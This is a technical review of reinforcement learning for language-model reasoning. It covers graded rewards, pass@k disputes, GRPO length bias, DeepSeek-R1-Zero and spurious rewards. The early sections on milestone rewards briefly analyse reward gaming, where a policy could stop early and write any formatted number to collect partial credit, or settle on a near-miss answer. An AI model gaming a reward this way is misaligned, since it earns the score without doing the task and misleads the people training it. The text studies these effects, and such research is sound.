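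For the graded reward, a language model with 32 billion parameters checked each rollout for five milestones, from setting up the factoring to removing the duplicate pair. These were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A final answer of 117 always earned 1, and 118, the result of forgetting the duplicate, earned 0.6. The rule deducted 0.3 if the rollout repeated itself without reaching the answer and 0.5 if it lacked a properly formatted final answer.

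| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prior raised | Unmodified | Prior suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0% |
| After training, sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After training, graded reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 128 samples. The unmodified model was right 5 times before training, 13 times after training with the sparse reward and 118 times after training with the graded one. The increase from 5 to 13 could be largely chance, but the increase to 118 could not.

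Partial credit helps because a full solution needs several steps to go right. If each of five steps succeeds half the time, all five succeed in only 3% of attempts. A sparse reward reinforces only those attempts, whereas a graded one can reinforce each step separately. Once each step succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed in 59% of attempts.

The result is still narrow. Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problem, with a judge built around its known solution. Only someone who has already solved the problem can write such milestones. The rule also gave full marks for an answer of 117, regardless of how the model reached it. However, they report that the trained model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the worked solution they had used to raise the prior.

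The suppressed model never gave the right answer, but under the graded reward its average score climbed to about 0.6. The rule gives a score of 0.6 for answering 118, or for reaching all five milestones and then writing another wrong number, so the model may have settled on one of these wrong answers.

### Partial credit that changes the best policy

Clay and colleagues made the later milestones worth more because equal bonuses can make stopping early attractive. Suppose each milestone earned 0.15 and a model has reached three of them. It can stop there and keep 0.45 by writing any number in the required format. If it continues, it finds the right answer with probability s, and otherwise reaches the length limit without a final answer and has nothing left after the deduction. Continuing is then better only if s is above 0.45. With Clay and colleagues' weights, the first three milestones are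 worth 0.20 in total, so the threshold drops to 0.20. With a reward for the final answer alone, continuing is better whenever s is above zero.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of partial credit that avoids this problem, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each partial answer s a potential Φ(s), which estimates how much progress it represents. Each step then earns the change in potential:

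$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Over a whole answer, the intermediate terms cancel and leave Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the prompt and s_T is the finished answer. If every finished answer has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s_0) for every answer to that prompt, so adding it doesn't change which policy is best. In the example above, a model that stopped after three milestones would lose the 0.45 it had collected.

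The same cancellation makes this shaping useless in ordinary GRPO. When each answer gets one score, shaping adds the same constant to every score in the group, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If every answer in the group fails, their advantages are therefore all still zero.

Shaping can help an algorithm that scores steps separately, but only if the algorithm credits each step mainly for what happens soon afterwards. If it credits a step with everything that follows, the potential acts as a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged. Unlike shaping, the milestone and edit-distance rewards leave some partial credit in the final score, so they can move a GRPO policy that has no successes yet, but they can also steer it towards a near miss.

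### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Clay and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the widely cited claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for this claim by comparing base models with their trained versions in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning (for coding and visual reasoning, the starting models were already instruction-tuned). They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem and calculated pass@k. The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

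Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 competition-style problems and keeping 821 others for testing.

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

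Coverage fell even on the training problems. But the early losses are small and depend on the algorithm. Three of the five alternatives to GRPO that Yue and colleagues tried ended with coverage slightly above the base model's 69.1% on the test problems. Most of the decline under GRPO came after step 150, when accuracy on new problems was rising only slowly.

Trained models mostly solved problems that their starting models could already solve. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which the starting model had not solved.

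Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model. They measured the base model's perplexity on a trained model's answers to two AIME problems. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens in a text. The perplexity was low, similar to that of answers the base model tends to write.

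Averaging over tokens weakens this evidence because a rare but decisive choice barely changes the average. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The Countdown results suggest that a policy can lose a solution through a few such choices near the start.

The behaviours that Clay and colleagues succeeded in training were also within the base model's reach by the pass@k standard. A model that solves the AIME problem in 3.92% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and the model that produced the quotation 0.48% of the time has a 71% chance of producing it at least once in 256. Clay and colleagues conclude that graded rewards can teach behaviours with vanishing support in the base model, but their experiments show only that graded rewards helped with rare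 behaviours. No model that started at 0% learned the target under either reward.

### Lucky guesses

A large k also gives a model many chances to be right by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that results at large k can therefore mislead when answers are numbers. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are correct. The score for random guessing drops quickly as τ rises.

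Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, instead counted a correct answer only if another language model judged its reasoning correct too. They called this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", or written-out reasoning. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

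They also explain why a verifier that checks only answers should favour sound reasoning. Let a be the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, b the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}}=\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{unsound}}=\frac{-p\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and p = 0.2, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. Sound reasoning gains whenever a is larger than b, provided that some rollouts contain it. The argument offers nothing for reasoning that the model never samples.

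Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and for five of six in AIME 2024, leaving out an ambiguous case. The base model's lead at large k also appeared in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

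It is hard to judge whether a model's reasoning is correct. Yue and colleagues print, as an example of correct reasoning, a base model's answer to a problem about the residents of a town and four kinds of possession. The final method is right, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the answer, 73, is correct.

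Guessing seems to matter less with newer models. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) compared two generations of models and found that the average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k fell from 19.7 percentage points to 4.1. The gap has to shrink when most answers are correct, so the stricter CoT-Pass@k adds little for such models, but it still makes a real difference for base models like the one Wen and colleagues tested.

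### Problems gained and lost

An average pass@k can stay the same while a model gains some problems and loses others. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared models problem by problem, with up to 16,384 samples each. Their main case was ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning whose developers had reported that it expands what a model can solve. (Four of those developers also worked on the new analysis.)

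ProRL uses a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a newer version of the policy. If the policy reached the optimum before each of n resets, the factor exp(r/β) in the formula for the best policy would become exp(nr/β). The policy can therefore move much further from its starting point than it could with a single fixed reference.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
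|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Sampling luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the excess for the two ProRL models is hard to attribute to chance. But there were also more problems to lose than to gain, because the starting model had solved 2,563 and failed on 841. ProRL's second version lost 6.8% of the solved problems and gained 5.7% of the failed ones.

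The totals combine tasks with very different results. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right on 96% of single attempts and its starting model on 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other tasks, including a different graph-colouring one, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Those three results are the study's best evidence that long training can help a model solve problems it could not solve before.

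Lost randomness explains only part of the losses. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trace some of the decline to interference between problems. Through the shared weights, an update on answer y to problem x also changes the probability of answer y′ to another problem x′. For a small learning rate η,

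$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

Rewarding a response y makes another response y′ less likely if the gradients of their log-probabilities have a negative dot product. Nguyen and colleagues found that correct solutions sampled from the base model became steadily less probable during training. Most of the rewarded rollouts come from problems the model already solves often, so the strategies used on those problems become more common and other strategies become rarer. Training only on problems with a low success rate, with an added penalty for moving away from the base model's answers, raised pass@k where plain GRPO lowered it.

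Supervised training on worked solutions widens coverage more reliably than reinforcement learning does. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a much higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems with each method. On Minerva, reinforcement learning gave a higher pass@1 than supervised training (40.8% against 36.0%) but a lower pass@256 (55.1% against 66.9%). The base model's pass@256 was 63.2%.

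However, after either kind of training, a model can miss some problems that it solved before, even as it solves new ones. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, gave three related models 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. The supervised and reinforcement-trained models each solved some problems that the base model had missed, but also missed some that it had solved.

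### Learning when every reward is zero

The hardest test is a task on which the model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, built one from star-shaped graphs, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The model reads a list of connections and must write out the path from the centre to a given end point. With ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded during training.

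Four methods failed on this task, including three designed to improve on plain training. One of the three, VinePPO, scores each reasoning step by how much it raises the success rate of several fresh continuations. When every continuation fails both before and after the step, the score is zero, so it gives the policy no more to learn from than the sparse reward does. A related method can use a different model to write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried this with helper models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, which gave at least half of the steps a non-zero score. The policy still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating characters. The researchers suspect that the helpers' abilities were too far from the policy's.

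When half of the training graphs were easier ones, with only five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones too through plain reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. It could earn rewards on the smaller graphs by following a branch to its end, going back and trying the next. The same procedure works on the larger graphs, so the model began to get correct answers there as well. A model trained on the smaller graphs alone solved about 65% of the hard ones.

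Easier problems helped only if they required the skill needed for the hard ones. On graphs with two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. On graphs with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the end point directly in the list. Neither strategy helped on the hard graphs. Training on a mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked, so it may not be necessary to choose the right difficulty in advance.

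Another option is to supply a few worked solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first sampled 256 answers per problem to find the problems a model could barely solve or not solve at all. They picked ten of each kind, had a stronger model write solutions, briefly trained the original model to imitate them and then ran ordinary GRPO. They did this three times, measuring the model's limits again in each round.

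Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points from the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. A few dozen examples from a teacher were enough for reinforcement learning to build on, but the result doesn't show that it would have found the new solutions without them.

### The dispute in late 2026

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so in a trivial sense the base model can already produce every possible answer. Wu and colleagues therefore ask whether a model's chance of solving a problem exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is one in ten thousand, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts already has the ability. But for someone who can make only ten attempts, training that makes the solution reliable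 adds a new ability.

In the graph experiment, a sparse reward and easier problems were enough to take a model from no observed successes to solving the task. This result doesn't fit the strong form of the claim by Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its base model's abilities. The evidence better supports their narrower finding that, with a sparse reward and no easier problems, standard training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and often loses some rare ones.

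These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems with one question and one answer. They don't show what happens in much larger models, or in long tasks where a model can try something, see the result and try again. Existing benchmarks may also become less useful for finding this out. Before reinforcement learning, the model that became AceReason-Nemotron 7B had already solved 1,440 of the 1,547 mathematics problems in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, so it could learn to solve at most 107 more.

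## How one style of reasoning comes to dominate

Developers rarely publish their base models' training data, so it is hard to tell where a trained model's preferred way of writing solutions came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of data. The mixtures contained problems with worked solutions in up to three formats, and nearly all also included general mathematical text and code.

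| Dataset | Format of the solutions | Problems with solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | A Python function that returns the answer | 12.3 million |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | A short program between special markers | 1.8 million |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | Ordinary prose and formulas | 14 million |

Each code format has features that a program can search for, so Zhao and colleagues could track how often a model used it. They then trained the models with PPO on problems from GSM8K, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, regardless of format.

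A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three datasets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM code during the first of ten passes through the training problems. Most of its gain in accuracy came in the same period, while its pass@64 ended slightly below where it began. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still gave some answers in prose. Its single-try accuracy was about the same, and its pass@64 held steady.

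Training also settled choices that don't affect correctness. One model learned only from TinyGSM, whose programs open with a comment restating the problem. At first it used a mixture of single and double quotation marks around that comment, but by the end of training it used one kind consistently.

### When the less accurate format wins

The dominant format changed with the model's size and pretraining mixture. In the table, "4×" means that pretraining went through a dataset four times.

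| Model size | Solution data | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three datasets | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 4× OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 8× OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM, 4× OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion | All three datasets | Prose |

The model in the second row started with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and only 28% in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's format came to dominate. This fits the bandit model. If the remaining 10% of answers always fail, the rarer format gains on the common one from the first step as long as its success rate is at least 1.09 times the common format's.

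The third row is an exception. That model started with a similar split, and TinyGSM was again the more accurate format, but OpenMathInstruct1 took over and overall accuracy fell. Small average updates in the bandit model can't lower the success rate, so sampling noise or overly large steps probably contributed. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of the training. It also happened with GRPO, where the model never recovered.

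The last row is the most surprising, because prose was the least common format at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM. If success rates are fixed, a strategy that is both less common and less accurate than another can't catch up through average updates. Either the success rates must have changed during training, or the updates must have affected the formats in ways the bandit model leaves out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose, while the smaller one relied on simple, predictable code. The larger model ended up more accurate than the small model trained on the same mixture, so its switch to prose may have been a good one.

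Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which samples 64 answers per problem and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. They restarted from the original base model in each round and fine-tuned it on the newest correct answers. The models shifted only mildly towards one format, and they were less accurate than those trained with PPO. Restarting from the base model probably limits how much one format's early lead can grow, which is the explanation Zhao and colleagues favour.

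The models learned more than a format. After training on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model pretrained with all three datasets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a harder benchmark. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.5 classify the errors that training had corrected, and most were misread questions or faulty algebra and logic.

### Longer answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known large-scale example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. DeepSeek gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. It gave no reward for length or self-checking.

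Guo, Yang and colleagues reported in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, September 2025) that their model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it more often checked its work, reconsidered a step or tried another approach. In one answer it stopped partway through its algebra, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started again.

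DeepSeek counted ten words associated with such behaviour, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their use rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, so part of these increases may be due to length.

The simplest explanation is that longer reasoning succeeded more often, so training reinforced it. An answer that includes a check can correct a mistake, and the verifier rewards the result even though it doesn't detect the correction itself. The gains on the MATH benchmark fit this explanation. Accuracy on the easier problems levelled off early at 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%. But DeepSeek's run had no comparison model limited to shorter answers, so it can't show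 how much of the improvement came from length.

### Habits already in the base model

Self-checking appeared before reinforcement learning began. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. Some of its answers contained "Aha!", "wait" and attempts to verify a result. Pretraining may explain this, since *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining data included many reasoning traces, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

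Liu and colleagues found more self-checking in R1-Zero than in its base model, but answers that contained it were not necessarily more accurate. Checking could still be useful. If a model checks mostly when something has already gone wrong, even helpful checks would appear in answers that were likely to fail.

Experiments that add or remove the habit are more informative. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same PPO settings. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

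Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Two models can't establish a general rule, so the researchers also fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had.

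Examples with wrong final answers worked as well as examples with correct ones. The examples therefore helped by getting Llama to try things in a way that reinforcement learning could reward, rather than by teaching it solutions. More text alone didn't help, since Llama still reached only about 30% to 35% when the examples contained an empty chain of thought or placeholder tokens that matched the length of the real reasoning.

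After Llama had seen examples of all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. Either of those two persisted when Gandhi and colleagues paired it with backtracking alone. Whether a habit lasts therefore seems to depend partly on the alternatives available to the model, as with the solution formats.

Counting words such as "wait" can miss a change in reasoning style. Early in training, Qwen wrote that a result was too high before trying something else. Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures.

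### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

Answers can also grow longer because of how the algorithm averages its updates. The standard GRPO formula adds up the contributions of a rollout's tokens and divides by the rollout's length. Liu and colleagues point out that a long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every rollout.

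Suppose half the rollouts in a group are correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table shows the weight on each token, with 1,000 as the constant.

| Rollout | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, constant divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |

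For example, an answer that is beyond repair by its 90th token will fail whether the model stops at 100 tokens or continues to 1,000. If the two options are equally likely and the group contains one rollout of each, then by the softmax rule the short rollout lowers the logit for stopping by 0.005 and raises the logit for continuing by 0.005. The long rollout does the reverse, but only by 0.0005. Overall, the logit for continuing rises by 0.009 relative to the logit for stopping, although continuing was no more successful. With a constant divisor, the two effects would cancel.

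Among correct answers, the bias instead favours short ones. At the start of an answer, when success and length may be unrelated, the two biases cancel on average because the positive and negative advantages in a group add up to zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore considers the effect minor in GRPO, though larger in a variant called GSPO. The biases stop cancelling once the text shows that an answer is likely to be wrong, so the model is expected to ramble from that point.

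Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by answer length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. Answers grew longer under both algorithms while rewards were rising, but under GRPO they kept growing after the rewards had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks without losing accuracy. Because it removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

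In a smaller test, *R²PO* (2026) compared an early and a later GRPO model on 100 GSM8K problems. Correct answers stayed at 212 tokens on average, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and wrong answers led to longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, which also suggests that the added length comes from the wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues found the same bias outside GRPO, in five public implementations of PPO that divide by length even though PPO's formula doesn't. But the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a unit and doesn't divide by length. If DeepSeek's code matched that formula, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers must have grown longer for another reason.

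### Penalties and limits on length

Developers can also make length part of the reward, for example by subtracting a cost λ for each token:

$$r=\text{correct}-\lambda L$$

Here "correct" is 1 or 0 and L is the number of tokens. A longer method has a higher average reward only if its gain in success rate exceeds λ times the number of extra tokens. Suppose the familiar method from the earlier puzzle takes 200 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, while the careful one takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time. The careful method is better only if λ is below 0.3/800, or 0.000375. On an easy problem that both methods always solve, any penalty favours the shorter one. A modest penalty could therefore teach a model to be brief on easy problems and thorough on hard ones, provided it can tell them apart.

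In GRPO, a small length penalty can have a large effect. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, the accuracy reward cancels out and only the length term remains. Suppose a group has eight wrong answers, four with 100 tokens and four with 1,000, and the penalty λ is 0.0001 per token. The rewards are −0.01 and −0.1, but dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for correct and wrong answers in an evenly split group. The model would learn to give short wrong answers to problems it can't yet solve, when it may need to explore longer approaches. Applying the penalty only to correct answers avoids this when every answer in the group is wrong.

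A limit on length acts as a crude penalty, since an answer that is cut off before it reaches a result earns nothing for accuracy. When training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek capped rollouts at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then raised the cap to 65,536. Accuracy and average length both jumped then, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jumps to the change. The old cap had apparently been holding back a style of reasoning that could succeed with more tokens. The surge in the model's use of "wait" came at about the same time, so the higher cap may have contributed to that too.

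A KL penalty can also unintentionally discourage long answers. Many PPO implementations subtract the penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer answer accumulates a larger total penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may keep answers from growing, and contrasts it with GRPO, which puts the penalty in the loss instead.

Other rewards for style can work the same way. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single answer, which its verifier didn't penalize. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language stayed consistent with this reward, but mixing got worse during training without it. With the reward, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

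### How few tokens need to change

A model's reasoning can look very different after training even if most of its token choices stay the same. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four pairs of base and trained models on MATH-500. They had the base model write each answer by always choosing its most likely token, and recorded the token to which the trained model gave the highest probability at each position.

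The two models disagreed at only about 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average it ranked about second. Choices outside the top five occurred at between 0.01% and 0.12% of all positions. The base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times higher where the two models disagreed than where they agreed, which is consistent with the earlier work on forking tokens.

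Akgül and colleagues then let the base model write again, but replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy matched the trained model's exactly, which was guaranteed because replacing every differing token reproduces the trained model's own answer. But few replacements were needed, about 5 to 20 in a 500-token answer at the measured rates. Inserting random alternatives instead gave no improvement over the base model.

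A second test was less certain to succeed. The researchers used the trained model's choice only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2, whether or not the two models disagreed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. The combination matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of models, came close for another and recovered a substantial part of the gain for the other two. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a good guide to where training matters, but the test still relied on the trained model to supply the right tokens.

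Akgül and colleagues built a method called ReasonMaxxer to test whether a model could learn those choices with little compute. It samples 20 answers to each of 150 problems and keeps 50 problems that the base model solves in some samples but not others. At high-entropy positions, it makes tokens from correct answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely. Elsewhere, a KL penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to their original values. The training adjusts a small set of added weights, less than 1% of the model's size.

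The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with the cost of training in brackets. Some costs for the two existing families of models are estimates. SimpleRL-Zoo used GRPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO.

| Qwen2.5 model | Base | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% ($200) | 24.6% ($1,200) | 28.2% ($4) |
| 7B | 35.1% | 41.0% ($600) | 48.5% ($6,300) | 47.2% ($5) |
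| 32B | 35.3% | 40.9% ($5,737) | 43.6% ($103,000) | 44.0% ($25) |

Whether the method is free of reinforcement learning, as Akgül and colleagues call it, depends on the definition. Its main formula is the policy gradient with a group-relative advantage, restricted to selected tokens, but the method does not repeatedly sample from an updated model. The results suggest that, for these models and benchmarks, one batch of the base model's scored answers contains most of what the model would learn from longer training.

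Some of the comparisons with existing models may be unreliable. One trained Qwen3-4B model scored 74.6% on MATH-500, up from 51.4% for its base model, but only 5.0% on the AMC 2023 competition, down from 21.6%. Such a large drop alongside such a large gain may mean that the prompt or answer format didn't suit the model.

Akgül and colleagues conclude that training selects among reasoning paths the base model already has and doesn't teach new capabilities. Their token counts can't establish this, because changing a few tokens can lead to an approach the base model would rarely have followed to the end. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared whole approaches. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base and from a version they trained on mathematics with GRPO, then used a language model to group the answers by method.

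After training, the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the base model used three methods, and the trained model used one of them, a binary search, in all 16 answers. But overall, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another coding question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of 16 answers. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of sets of 16 answers, so these samples can't show that a method was new to the model, but they do show that training can make a rare method the usual one.

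Cheng and colleagues also offer an account of how a style spreads to problems outside the training set. In their simplified model, the policy first picks a strategy z and then carries it out. The choice depends on fixed features of the prompt, and the training prompts have no features in common. After training on prompts x₁ to x_n, the probability of choosing z on a new prompt x′ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i}$$

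where c_i measures how much the new prompt overlaps with training prompt x_i. Small overlaps add up. If training makes one strategy's odds against another ten times higher on each of 100 prompts, and each has an overlap of 0.02 with the new one, the odds there rise by a factor of 10^(100 × 0.02), or 100.

The formula does not depend on whether the strategy works on the new prompt. A style that was rewarded in training on mathematics problems can therefore displace a better one on other tasks. In the experiments, training on the same mathematics problems raised the mathematics scores of both a Qwen and a Gemma model, but on many other tasks it raised one model's score and lowered the other's.

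## Random rewards that still raise scores

In the experiments so far, a style of reasoning spread because answers that used it scored well, but a style can also spread when the score has nothing to do with the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO and replaced the usual verifier with progressively worse ones. In the most extreme case, a coin flip decided each reward.

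Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500. The table shows the gain in percentage points after 300 steps.

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the known solution | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the base model's most common answer in 64 tries | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | it matches a label that is known to be wrong | +24.1 |
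| Random | a coin lands heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains an answer in the required box | +13.8 |

The wrong labels were answers the model itself often gave. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the right answer, so the rewarded reasoning was mostly sound. They also suggest that a rollout had to reach a readable answer to match a label. Neither explanation applies to the coin-flip reward, which was given regardless of the answer.

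General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of these rewards. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse when the reward was random or wrong.

### Python code that nothing runs

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It had no way to run the code, so it predicted the output. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), for example, it wrote a short program and predicted an output of 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. It then converted this to 3√13.

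Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Training with correct rewards also raised this share at first, but it fell again as the model got better at reasoning in prose.

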